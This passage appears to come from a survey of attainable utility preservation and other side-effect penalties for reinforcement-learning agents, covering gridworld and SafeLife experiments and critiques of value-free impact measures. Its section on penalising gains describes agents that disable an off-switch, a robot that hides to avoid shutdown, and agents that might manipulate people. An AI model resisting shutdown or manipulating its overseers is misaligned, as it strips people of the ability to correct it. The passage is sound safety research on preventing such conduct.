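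The result in Damage suggests that the argument needs a slightly different premise about how values change. Causing the side effect was disastrous for the designer's objective but roughly neutral for a typical random one, so their values did not fall together. The AUP agent still avoided the person because its penalty counts changes in either direction. For the penalty to work, the damage has to change the values of random goals but does not have to lower them.

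Another comparison used the exact opposite of the designer's objective, which rewards the agent for causing the side effect. On this objective, AUP scored lower by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. Postponing damage loses little even if someone turns out to want it, because the agent can still push the box into the corner later. But once the agent has trapped the box, it can't free it, even if someone turns out to want that.

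The paper also gives a mathematical reason for keeping options open. Suppose that at every step there is a probability $p$ that someone tells the agent the true objective. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}(s)$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward in state $s$ over all the objectives that might be true, and $\bar{V}(s)$ is their average attainable value from that state. When $p$ is small, the agent should mostly pursue its best guess about the objective. When $p$ is larger, it should put more weight on being able to pursue whatever it learns next. This supports the general idea of trading reward against future options, but the researchers do not prove that AUP's particular formula makes this trade correctly.

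### Why gains count too

Although an agent with more options can do more of what people want, penalising it for becoming more capable helps its designers remain able to correct it. The formula above would instead reward the agent for increasing its average attainable value. The thesis gives the example of a factory robot that predicts its own shutdown and hides. Hiding raises the values of nearly all its auxiliary goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

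As in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch tests, the agents that penalised only losses disabled the switch in Correction, while full AUP left it alone. The forum post links each direction of change to a way designers can fail to get what they want. A penalty on losses addresses the risk that the agent becomes less able to do the right thing, and a penalty on gains addresses the risk that people become less able to make it do so. The post adds that an AUP agent might still manipulate people, as long as it did not gain power by doing so.

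Penalising gains also discourages improvements. In the example with four goals, an action that raised the values from 10, 8, 6 and 4 to 12, 9, 8 and 7 would have a penalty of 8, the same as breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues mention a vacuuming robot that accidentally turns on a stove burner, which makes it quicker to cook an omelette. A penalty seems reasonable here, but the same rule would discourage the robot from clearing a blocked doorway unless its task reward outweighed the penalty.

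The experiments in the 2022 paper leave some doubt about how much the vertical bars matter outside the off-switch case. Turner and colleagues also tried a formula without the bars, and in both worlds the agents behaved as they did with them. As printed, that formula would reward an agent for *lowering* its attainable values, so it is hard to see why it would protect the box. Neither world contained an off-switch, where the bars should matter most.

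### Why easily reversed actions are cheap

An agent has to move around to do anything useful, and every move affects how quickly it could reach other places. AUP can only work if these changes are small compared with those from real damage. Turner and colleagues prove a bound on them in the 2020 paper. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$ steps, with certainty both ways. Then for every possible goal

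$$\left| V(s) - V(s') \right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V$ is the attainable value of that goal and $k$ is the larger of $k_1$ and $k_2$.

The reasoning is the same as for an agent that can return to its starting state. If the agent would have been better off in $s$, it can go back in $k$ steps, at worst earning 0 instead of 1 on each. The argument also works in reverse if moving to $s'$ was an improvement.

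At a discount factor of 0.97, which the 2020 paper used, a change that takes one step to reverse can alter a goal's value by at most 1. If reversing it takes ten steps, the limit is (1 − 0.97¹⁰)/0.03, or about 8.75. If the agent can never reverse it, the limit is 1/0.03, or about 33.3. The following table compares these limits with those for two other discount factors.

| Steps needed to return | Limit at 0.9 | Limit at 0.97 | Limit at 0.996 |
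|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.75 | 9.8 |
| No return | 10 | 33.3 | 250 |

A higher discount factor makes the loss from an ordinary move smaller relative to the loss from the worst irreversible change. A change that takes ten steps to reverse could cause 65% of the largest possible loss at a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 4% at 0.996, the value used in the gridworld study.

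The bound shows that easily reversed actions have small penalties, but not that irreversible ones have large penalties. The penalty for breaking a vase could be anything from zero to the maximum, depending on how much less the auxiliary goals are worth without it. The bound also applies to only one change at a time. The small penalties for the steps of a long walk can add up to more than the penalty for breaking something, as with the ten-step detour round the vase.

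Another limitation is that the theory shows movement penalties are small only in worlds without chance events. A reviewer of the 2020 NeurIPS paper raised this objection to an earlier version of the theory. With chance events, only the general limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$ applies, and this is at least 20 for any discount factor above 0.95. Experiments are then needed to determine whether ordinary moves receive small penalties.

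### Choosing the penalty strength

A weak penalty does little to deter the agent from causing damage. In Options, Turner and colleagues found that agents began to trap the box again when the penalty became small. If the penalty is strong, the agent does nothing. In the gridworlds, it never ended an episode by reaching the goal when the penalty strength was above 1.

This limit comes from the way the penalty is scaled. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal afterwards, and all the auxiliary values fall to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent receives $1-\beta$ for finishing. At the default strength of $\beta = 0.67$, it still gains 0.33, which must exceed the total penalty for its other steps. At a strength of 1.2, it would lose 0.2 by finishing, so it does better by staying idle. A task that does not end the episode has no such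 fixed limit.

The usable range also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. The calculation for the robot and the vase left out discounting. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the original version of the example, a strength of 0.67 would no longer be enough to protect the vase. The route through the vase would be worth 0.478 and the way round 0.445, because discounting lowers the value of a reward that arrives two steps later. The robot would take the safe route only at strengths between about 0.88 and 2.71. Above that range, it would stay where it was.

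The thesis recommends starting with a high strength and lowering it until the agent does its job effectively. The designer needs to observe only the visible reward, as with the rule that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020 for their future-task bonus. This method would also give the right result in the example with a discount factor of 0.9. As the strength falls, going around the vase becomes better than doing nothing at 2.71, while going through it becomes better than doing nothing only at 1.94. The robot would therefore start doing its job without breaking the vase.

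But the procedure depends on the penalty ranking the two routes correctly. With no discounting and a ten-step detour, the route through the vase becomes worthwhile first, and the designer would stop lowering the strength there because the robot completes its task. Armstrong and Levinstein's worry also still applies, since a designer who lowers the strength in large steps could skip the safe range.

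How the penalty's strength changes during training matters too. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent first learned its task and then learned to do it with fewer side effects. They warn that if the penalty is too strong, the agent has no time to adapt what it has learned and does nothing instead. When they raised the final strength well beyond 0.5, their agents stopped moving.

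There is less guidance on how strong the penalty should be in principle. The thesis loosely describes the strength as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. The 2022 paper shows more specifically that a penalty on lost attainable value should have a strength of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is again the probability per step that someone reveals the true objective. The strength should be about 0.11 if $p$ is 0.1, and 1 if $p$ is 0.5. These figures apply to a penalty that is not divided by the scale, so a designer can't use them directly in the gridworld formula.

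### Is it only a penalty on movement?

AUP may get these results simply by making agents reluctant to move, since any move changes the values of random goals and an agent that moves less is less likely to break things. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Turner and colleagues found that agents with a low discount factor received large penalties for moving, because their auxiliary values depended heavily on their immediate surroundings. This is consistent with the bound on reversible changes, which allows ordinary moves to be penalized almost as heavily as irreversible damage when the discount factor is low.

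However, at the default settings this explanation does not account for the results in Options, where the safe route is the longer one. If every move carried the same penalty, the shorter route would have the smaller total, and the agent would trap the box or stay where it was. In the vase example, a flat penalty of 1.3 per step would total 5.2 for the straight route and 7.8 for the way round, so the robot would break the vase. AUP agents took the longer route and reached the goal, so trapping the box must have added more penalty than the extra moves did.

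In Correction, full AUP left the switch alone because its inaction rollouts accounted for the shutdown. An agent that never moved would also pass, so this result doesn't rule out that a penalty on movement alone stopped the agent. But the model-free version had the same penalty strength and still moved to the switch and disabled it, so the penalty on movement was evidently too weak to stop it.

According to the forum post, the penalty depends mainly on how much power over the future the agent gains or loses, and only secondarily on whether it moves about or nudges objects. Walking across a room typically brings the agent closer to the best states for some goals and further from those for others. Each goal's value changes only slightly, and the average hardly changes. Trapping a box, by contrast, lowers the values of many goals at once, by more than the agent could restore in a few steps.

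The gridworld study did not include an agent with a fixed penalty for each move, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations directly. This comparison is less necessary in Options, given the argument from the longer route. It would be more informative in Damage, where the person moves and the agent may be able to avoid them by waiting, since a no-op has no penalty.

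## A test on fragile patterns in the Game of Life

Each gridworld in the first AUP experiments had at most a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of computer-generated game levels with billions of possible states, where damage can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley designed these levels in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to test whether an agent can learn not to disrupt its surroundings without being told what to leave alone.

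### A world that keeps changing

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which every cell is either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives. All other cells die or stay dead.

A square block of four living cells never changes on its own, because each cell has three living neighbours. If the block loses one cell, the gap has three living neighbours and fills again at the next step. If it loses two, each remaining cell has only one living neighbour, and both die. Building beside the block can also damage it, because a new living cell that touches two of the block's cells gives each a fourth neighbour, and both die.

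The agent moves around this grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so that they neither die nor come to life. Without this rule, a single cell created in an empty area would die before the agent could add a second.

Because of the freezing, an agent can damage a changing pattern just by coming near it. Three living cells in a row normally form a "blinker", which flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. Suppose the row is horizontal and the agent stands two cells above the middle one. The agent touches none of the three but freezes the dead cell in between, which was about to come to life. That leaves only two living cells at the next step, and both die one step later. A penalty for touching living cells would miss this damage, but it would apply in full if the agent removed one cell from a block that then repaired itself.

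### Green patterns and the hidden score

Colours distinguish the parts of a level that belong to the task from everything else. In creation tasks, the agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a blue target area. In removal tasks, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if an added cell later dies or a removed cell returns. It also earns 1 point for reaching the exit. Some levels contain spawners, which produce yellow living cells at random.

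The green patterns are the protected objects. They are often next to the targets or interwoven with them, and disturbing them does not change the agent's reward. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty specifically for disturbing green cells.

To score the damage, the evaluator compares the green cells on the agent's board with those on a copy where the agent did nothing. Boards with random elements never develop the same way twice, so comparing two single moments would count chance differences as damage. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let both boards run for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and record how much of that time each cell is alive and green. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least total cost of turning one into the other by moving, adding and removing cells. Moving a cell by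 $x$ places horizontally and $y$ places vertically costs

$$\tanh\left(\frac{|x| + |y|}{5}\right)$$

Moving a cell one place therefore adds 0.20 to the score, and moving it five places adds 0.76. Creating or removing a cell adds 1. An agent scores 0 if it leaves every green pattern alone on a board without random elements, and 4 if it wipes out a block of four cells. Turner and colleagues adopted this score and give 4 as a rule of thumb for disturbing one green pattern.

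The score uses the inaction baseline and covers only green cells. The AUP penalty uses the stepwise baseline and measures attainable value, so the agent doesn't train on the measure used to evaluate it.

Practice alone did not make agents safe. When Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents only for the task, side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but did not fall further as the agents got better at the task.

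### One number as the auxiliary goal

SafeLife has too many states for auxiliary goals that give each state its own random reward, so in the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues built a simpler goal from the game screen in three stages.

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent chooses its actions at random while the program stores images of the screen. The program then trains an autoencoder on these images. This is a pair of neural networks, of which the first, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code and the second tries to rebuild the image from it. Here the code is a single number.
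2. The encoder's number becomes the reward for the only auxiliary goal. For the next million steps, another network learns the Q-values for this goal.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trains on the task with the penalty, while the Q-values for the auxiliary goal stay fixed.

The penalty is the AUP formula with one goal and without the scaling used in the gridworlds. It compares acting with not acting for only one step, so computing it doesn't require simulating later steps. The same one-step comparison failed the off-switch test in the gridworlds, and that test can't be repeated in SafeLife because it has no off-switch.

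Nobody chose what the encoder's number should represent. The program shrank the images and kept only their brightness, so the encoder did not receive the colours that mark the green patterns. Although Turner and colleagues call the goal randomly generated, it is less arbitrary than the gridworld goals, because the encoder was trained on images of the levels and its number probably reflects something that varies between them.

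One illustration closely resembles the room with the vase. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and fragile green cells lie along the way. An agent without the penalty went through the cells and destroyed them. An AUP agent starting from the same position took a path that left them intact.

### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the same total number of steps, but had no penalty. They tested three creation tasks and one removal task. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained each kind of agent several times on each set. They tuned the method's settings only on the easiest task and used them for all four.

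| Task | Side effects of AUP, compared with no penalty | Reward of AUP, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removal | About 75% | About the same |
| Creation, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Creation, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced damage to the green patterns in every task, although neither the reward nor the penalty referred to them. The reduction varied a great deal, and in the removal task the agent still did three quarters as much damage as it did without the penalty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, describes the method as scaling up without sacrificing performance on the intended task, a description that fits three of the four tasks.

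In the task with spawners, AUP agents finished in 67% of the time that unpenalised agents took and earned more reward, so they did not avoid damaging the patterns by staying still. In the creation task with more green cells, AUP agents earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for unpenalised agents, so inactivity may explain part of the reduction in side effects.

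Even the best figure, 27.8% of the side effects of unpenalised agents on the easiest task, is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on that task, with the same settings but newly generated levels, AUP agents had just over half the side effects of unpenalised agents and 98% of their reward. The figure for the task with spawners also changed, from 46% in a draft that reviewers read to 39% in the final paper.

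One reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues pointed out that several of the main results overlapped considerably between methods, and asked what a given percentage reduction would mean in a more realistic environment. A lower total could come from disturbing fewer patterns or from disturbing the same number less severely, and the difference may matter a lot when the patterns stand for vases.

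### A plain penalty on change

Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a state-difference penalty on the cells of the board. In the removal task and the creation task with more green cells, these agents did less damage than the AUP agents. In the easiest task, both kinds of agent caused few side effects. On a board that never changes by itself, a designer who cared only about the green patterns might reasonably prefer this much simpler penalty.

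However, the penalty had an advantage in these tasks. On a static board, the agent causes every difference from the starting state, and many of those differences are in green cells. The penalty therefore came close to the hidden score without naming a colour.

The agents with this penalty also earned less reward than the AUP agents in all four tasks. Turner and colleagues attributed this to how each penalty treats reversible changes. An AUP agent could push a crate aside and receive only a small penalty, because it could push the crate back later, while the plain penalty applied for as long as the crate was out of place.

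With random spawners, agents trained with the plain penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had found the same weakness earlier, and their measurements show how it leads to interference. They trained agents to remove red cells on levels with spawners, and scored damage to yellow patterns separately, as a percentage of the maximum possible. This damage rose from 9% without a penalty to 91% with a penalty of 0.5 per changed cell, because new yellow cells counted as changes and the agents destroyed yellow patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state. Damage to green patterns fell only from 28% to 23%.

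The results were even worse in the navigation levels, where the agent only had to reach the exit and could cross either a fragile green pattern or a yellow one that would grow back. Without a penalty, agents reached the exit in 64% of attempts. A penalty of only 0.1 per changed cell reduced this to 6.7%, while damage to the green patterns stayed about the same.

Turner and colleagues measured side effects only on green cells, so their results do not show whether AUP agents left the spawners alone. The agents should have had no reason to interfere with the spawners under the stepwise baseline, and their high reward in that task makes it unlikely that they spent much time doing so.

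### Random projections and extra goals

If preserving almost any goal protects the green patterns, the encoder should not be essential. Turner and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a random projection, which multiplies the brightness of each part of a shrunken image by a fixed random number and adds up the results, so the goal contains nothing learned from the levels.

In the removal task, agents with this goal did as much damage as agents with no penalty. They also did worse than the encoder version in both creation tasks without spawners. In the task with spawners, however, they matched the encoder version's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than unpenalised agents. One sentence in the paper says that the random projection did extremely poorly in that task, which contradicts the paper's reported numbers and discussion.

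The comparison may also be unfair to the random projection. The paper lists a penalty strength of 0.001 for it, while the strength for the encoder version rose to 0.1. The two goals may produce rewards of very different sizes, so these strengths are not directly comparable. Still, a badly chosen strength for the random projection could partly explain its weaker results.

Adding more goals did not help either. Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight goals on the easiest task, and agents with more than two did poorly. This surprised them because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

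Their description of the test makes the result harder to interpret. They kept all other settings at their defaults, including the single-number code, so the auxiliary reward was simply the encoder's output. Taken literally, this means that all eight goals were the same, with eight separately trained networks estimating the same goal's values. The test would then provide little evidence about whether a more *varied* set of goals protects more.

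With a longer code of 4, 16 or 64 numbers, the program can create different goals by giving each number a random weight. In most settings, longer codes led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues also found that the agents had more trouble learning these goals, so poor estimates of attainable value may have caused the additional side effects. A reviewer objected that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer code from that of worse estimates.

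### Familiar levels and new ones

In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training, so an agent could have learned a safe path through each level without learning to be careful in general. Amodei and colleagues had proposed an experiment in which the vases move in every episode, to rule this out. SafeLife comes with 100 fixed test levels for each type of task, but Turner and colleagues did not report results on them.

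Further runs on the easiest task partly fill this gap. Agents trained on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode. Those given a new level each time could not memorise levels, so their results over the final 100 episodes show how they behaved on unfamiliar ones. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but for each number, even the worst AUP setting did less damage than training without a penalty. This is probably the study's strongest evidence that the penalty does more than correct the agents' routes through particular levels.

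With the default code of one number, reward fell as the number of levels grew, perhaps because one number cannot describe so many different boards. When every level was new, a code of 16 numbers did better and reduced side effects considerably without reducing reward. A designer who had chosen the code length by testing on eight levels would have picked the wrong one for a more varied world.

Results also varied between sets of eight levels. In a post about the paper, Turner and colleagues list this variation among their open questions and ask how often AUP does relatively badly because of the levels it happens to get. That frequency can't be determined from the averages over four sets.

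Learning the auxiliary goal would also be a problem outside a simulation. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, then spends a million steps learning to pursue the encoder's goal with no penalty for side effects. A robot that did this in a room full of vases would break many of them before the penalty first applied. One reviewer doubted that so much random exploration would be practical in realistic environments, which may also lack a clear no-op.

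### Why one goal might be enough

A single goal was enough in such a large world, although the small Options gridworld had needed about five, and this is the result that most needs explaining.

Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals, so the value of any one goal is likely to fall. The result fits this premise that the values of different goals rise and fall together, but the weaker performance of the random projection counts against it. If the premise held, a randomly chosen goal should have worked about as well as the encoder's.

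The kind of goal may matter more than the number of goals. The gridworld goals gave unrelated rewards to neighbouring states, so damage could easily leave the best reachable state for any one goal unchanged. The encoder and the random projection both compute one number from the whole visible board, and a change to any visible part can shift that number a little. Many kinds of damage might therefore affect even one such goal. That would not explain why the encoder did better than the projection.

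The penalty may also have helped the agents learn their task. AUP agents started training on the easiest task 1.1 million steps later than unpenalised agents but had overtaken them by step 2.8 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty worked partly as reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour sooner. Some of the reduction in damage might then come from greater skill, but skill is unlikely to explain all of it, because Wainwright and Eckersley's agents stopped becoming safer long before they stopped improving at the task.

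A note at the top of the post by Turner and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the usual explanation. According to the note, rewards determine how strongly each experience changes the network, and it is a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying the agent's goal. On that view, the penalty may have trained the agent to avoid green patterns out of habit, without weighing what it could still achieve afterwards.

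Further comparisons could have helped to choose between these explanations. One reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues asked whether the task reward would work as the auxiliary goal, and also asked for a comparison with reachability penalties. The published study includes neither, so it provides no evidence that AUP protects the green patterns better than relative reachability would.

It is also unclear why AUP did so much better with random spawners than in the removal task, which seems simpler. One possible reason is that the removal task requires the agent to destroy living patterns. The penalty may then discourage both useful and harmful destruction, so a penalty weak enough to permit the useful kind would give less protection against the harmful kind.

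All the protected patterns were on the same small board as the agent. A June 2021 edit to the forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation* warns that effects far from the agent may not change its auxiliary values. An agent might damage something on the other side of the world, for example through a computer network, without losing any of its ability to pursue a goal that depends on its immediate surroundings.

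### Later work with SafeLife

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the study for a spotlight presentation, and one reviewer called it ground-breaking, though only as a proof of concept. Its agents were small networks that took about eight hours to train on one graphics processor. Much stronger learning methods have appeared since, but there seems to be no published independent replication, and little later work has tested AUP in SafeLife.

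SafeLife had a public leaderboard by October 2020, announced in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (Wainwright, 2020) as a competitive benchmark for safer AI. In the same month, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents together. The first learned only to keep SafeLife's measure of side effects low, while the second learned the task, with a penalty for choosing its actions very differently from the first. Once trained on one task, the first agent could also guide agents on other tasks, which the researchers tested on 100 levels not used in training. But the first agent learned directly from a signal about side effects, which AUP tries to do without, and the researchers did not compare SARL with AUP.

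In 2022, Turner and colleagues returned to gridworlds to test AUP on objectives that the agent never saw. They explain that the tests required calculating attainable value exactly, and that SafeLife is "far too large" for this.

The closest thing to a replication is a set of undated slides by two students at Oregon State University, where Turner and his co-authors also worked. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, Saxena and Crowley applied AUP to SafeLife's navigation levels, which the 2020 study had left out. The lowest side-effect score in a valid run was 5.165 without a penalty and 3 with AUP. They also built a version in which one network learned the task and the random goals at the same time. Its lowest score was 2.861 with one goal, 2.806 with two, and 2 with four or eight.

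Extra goals seemed to help here. Each goal came from a separate output of a network with fixed random weights, so the goals differed from one another, unlike those the 2020 paper seems to describe. But these figures are each method's best result, not its average, so a single lucky run could account for any of them. Saxena and Crowley also tried a version with memory, which they hoped would connect actions with more distant side effects, but they got no clear result because they ran out of computing resources.

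Other work has continued to use the underlying idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses the stepwise inaction baseline and is penalised for the average loss across several learned value functions. Unlike full AUP, this method does not penalise gains.

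## Which side effects matter, and to whom

The usual explanation for AUP's results in SafeLife is that destroying a green pattern changes what the agent could achieve. If so, AUP will protect other objects only where the damage people want to avoid also changes what the agent could achieve. Many kinds of damage do, but there are important exceptions.

### A pebble and a vase

Suppose a room contains a vase and a pebble, and a robot can break either but mend neither. Each object is whole or broken, so there are four configurations. Breaking either object leaves two of them reachable. If every configuration has the same weight, undiscounted relative reachability gives both actions a penalty of 0.5.

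AUP with random goals also penalizes breaking the vase and breaking the pebble equally on average. A far-sighted agent pursuing a random goal goes to the configuration with the highest reward and stays there. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of four averages 0.8 and the best of two averages 0.667, so breaking either object lowers the average reward the agent can get by 0.133 per step. A particular set of goals may favour the vase, but it is just as likely to favour the pebble.

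This matters when the robot has to break either the vase or the pebble. Suppose the vase stands on a four-step path to the delivery point, the pebble lies on a five-step path, and there is no other path. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the paths are worth 0.729 and 0.656 before any penalty. The robot would break either object on its second step, so the penalties are equal and don't affect the comparison. It therefore breaks the vase whenever the penalty is weak enough for it to deliver at all.

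Equal weights can also make the vase's protection depend on the number of pebbles. The table below shows the effect of breaking the vase in three rooms.

| Other objects in the room | Relative-reachability penalty | Average loss per step for a random goal |
|---|---|---|
| One whole pebble | 0.5 | 0.133 |
| Ten whole pebbles | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Ten broken pebbles | 0.0005 | 0.167 |

The vase is worth the same to its owner in all three rooms, but how well each method protects it depends on the other objects present. With relative reachability, a robot that has already cracked ten pebbles on a gravel drive has little further reason to spare the vase. With random goals, the robot has little reason to spare it while the pebbles are still whole. Eleven objects have 2,048 configurations, and breaking the vase leaves 1,024 within reach, usually including one almost as good as the best of all. These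 figures assume that each configuration's reward is unrelated to the others, so the result could differ for a smoother goal, such as the one in SafeLife.

### Things the agent cannot use

Suppose a cleaning robot cuts the strings of a piano. If its auxiliary goals are tasks it has learned, such as dusting and carrying, it can still do them as well as before. Adding "play the piano" as a goal wouldn't help, because the robot couldn't play before either. Relative reachability does register the damage if the state description includes the strings, since the robot can no longer reach any state in which they are intact.

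Even with a complete description, the undiscounted penalty doesn't count a loss that falls entirely on someone else. If a robot puts a tool on a shelf that only it can reach, other people lose access to the tool, but the penalty is zero because the robot can still bring about every state.

### Effects out of sight

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects may not change the agent's auxiliary values. For example, a robot that leaves a tap running could flood the flat below without any penalty.

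Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that even an agent with a complete set of human values could cause catastrophic side effects, because it would not know all the consequences of its actions. They also note that relative reachability requires the agent to observe the whole state, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) might work with any value function the agent can learn. This makes AUP easier to use when the agent sees only part of its world, but a value function learned from one room may still leave out effects on the flat below.

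An agent that predicts more can have the opposite problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that a powerful physics engine would make chaotic systems such as the weather a greater obstacle, because the agent could foresee more of the changes its ordinary movements cause. Daniel Filan, interviewing Krakovna on the podcast AXRP (2021), gave the example of a butterfly whose wings alter the weather a year later. He contrasted this with someone deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city, and asked how the two differ, other than in how much people care.

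Part of the answer is that nobody can predict what the butterfly will do. The comparison of probabilities that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed would therefore detect the hurricane but not the butterfly. But it would not explain why a hurricane over a city is worse than one over empty ocean.

### Harm that ends

Some damage doesn't reduce what anyone can do later. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing the tool. Other agents can't do their work in the meantime. When the shift ends, the agent can put the tool back, and every later task is as achievable as before.

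A penalty on lost options has little effect here because taking the tool hardly reduces the agent's own options, and the agent can return it at any time. Under the stepwise baseline, keeping the tool adds no penalty, because the agent would also keep it by doing nothing.

In this case the premise about the true objective also fails. The true objective may include everyone's work, but once the tool is back, the objective's attainable value is the same as at the end of an ordinary shift. The harm is the work people couldn't do while the tool was missing. Turner and colleagues accept actions that merely waste time, which is reasonable when only the agent's time is at stake, but less reasonable when the agent spends an hour blocking a patient's way to the bathroom.

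### Side effects that people welcome

Other changes are large but harmless, or even useful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce toxic waste and others produce only harmless substances such as oxygen.

Suppose two reactions each earn a production reward of 1 per hour, but in that hour one releases 10 kg of oxygen and the other 2 kg of poison. At a penalty of 0.05 per kilogram released, the oxygen reaction scores 0.5 and the poisonous one 0.9. At 0.6 per kilogram, both scores are negative, so the plant shuts down. No positive penalty makes the system choose the oxygen reaction, because it releases more mass for the same reward.

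Schimpf and Fluri also consider a system that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. People would presumably want it to do so, but a penalty on impact discourages the removal. A measure that counts only losses would neither discourage nor encourage it. They conclude that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all fail to distinguish good high impact from bad. Their review offers arguments rather than experiments, but the methods' formulas support this conclusion when all goals have equal weight.

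### Why a measure needs information about value

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a bucket of water beside a shallow pool. The fastest way for a robot to reach its destination is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them is hard. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nothing can replace it.

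The argument that such cases suggest has four premises:

1. Two changes can look alike to a measure that contains no information about value, yet differ greatly in how much they matter to people.
2. Such a measure gives both changes the same penalty.
3. If the agent gains equally from both changes, it will therefore make both or neither.
4. An agent that makes both will cause serious damage, and one that makes neither will be of little use.

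A safe and useful impact measure therefore needs some information about what people value. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna says a useful measure probably can't be built without it. She credits the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, though she is not sure how much she likes the bucket example.

The premise that the two changes look alike is most plausible for sentimental value. A measure can detect some other kinds of importance from their consequences. For example, spilling a carefully prepared salt solution would affect every goal that requires one, because the agent would have to make it again. If the water were about to go into a nuclear reactor, a good enough model would predict that spilling it would change the future much more. But the bathwater may matter to only one person, and the reason can't be found in the water's physical properties.

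The premise that an agent must choose between damage and uselessness is easier to dispute, since a designer could accept some inefficiency and have the robot walk round every bucket. Armstrong replies that almost every action is irreversible in some respect, so an agent that avoided every change that could matter for some possible goal would do nothing. This objection is stronger against a strict prohibition than against a penalty, because a penalty lets the agent make changes when its task is important enough. But a penalty that weighs every change equally would permit the wrong changes about as often as the right ones.

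Turner disagrees with how the problem is framed. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he says that it rests on unnecessary assumptions about how to solve impact. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that the idea of a side effect requires a goal, to determine which effects are on the side, and an ontology (a way of dividing the world into separate things), to determine what counts as an effect. He thinks this way of accounting for impact misses the point, which is why he avoided vase examples early in the series that includes this essay.

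Turner's main concern is whether an agent takes away people's ability to get what they want. A measure could prevent this without assigning any value to the bathwater. This supports the claim that AUP helps prevent catastrophe more strongly than the claim that it protects whatever a designer forgot to mention.

### Where the information enters

A designer has to choose a state description, a set of goals, a baseline and a penalty strength. Any of these choices can carry information about value, but only the description and the goals can protect the vase more than the pebble.

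Suppose the description also records whether a whole vase contains flowers, and the robot can add or remove them. Breaking the vase now rules out four of the six configurations, for a penalty of 0.667, while breaking the pebble rules out three, for a penalty of 0.5. If the description recorded which way up a whole pebble lies instead of whether the vase contains flowers, the two penalties would be swapped. The designer affects the penalties by deciding which differences are worth recording, even though nobody has assigned a value to either object.

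Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a similar decision when they suggest measuring impact with a large number of "well-chosen variables". Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work, says that deciding which variables an agent should leave undisturbed involves complicated value judgements. Leaving out a variable is also a judgement. A robot whose model doesn't include salt can't protect the industrial solution, however heavily the designer penalises change.

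The choice of goals allows a more direct adjustment. Lindner and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP as versions of one formula:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\left(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\right)$$

Here $V_x$ is the attainable value of goal $x$, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines how gains and losses count. AUP gives every goal the same weight and counts the absolute difference. Suppose instead that having a whole vase has a weight of 0.9 and having a whole pebble has a weight of 0.1. If each goal is worth 1 when its object is whole and 0 when it is broken, the penalty is 0.9 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for breaking the pebble.

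The baseline can't rank the two objects, because both are whole in the starting state and would stay whole if the robot did nothing. Choosing a baseline is a broader judgement about whether to trust the room as people left it or the processes already under way.

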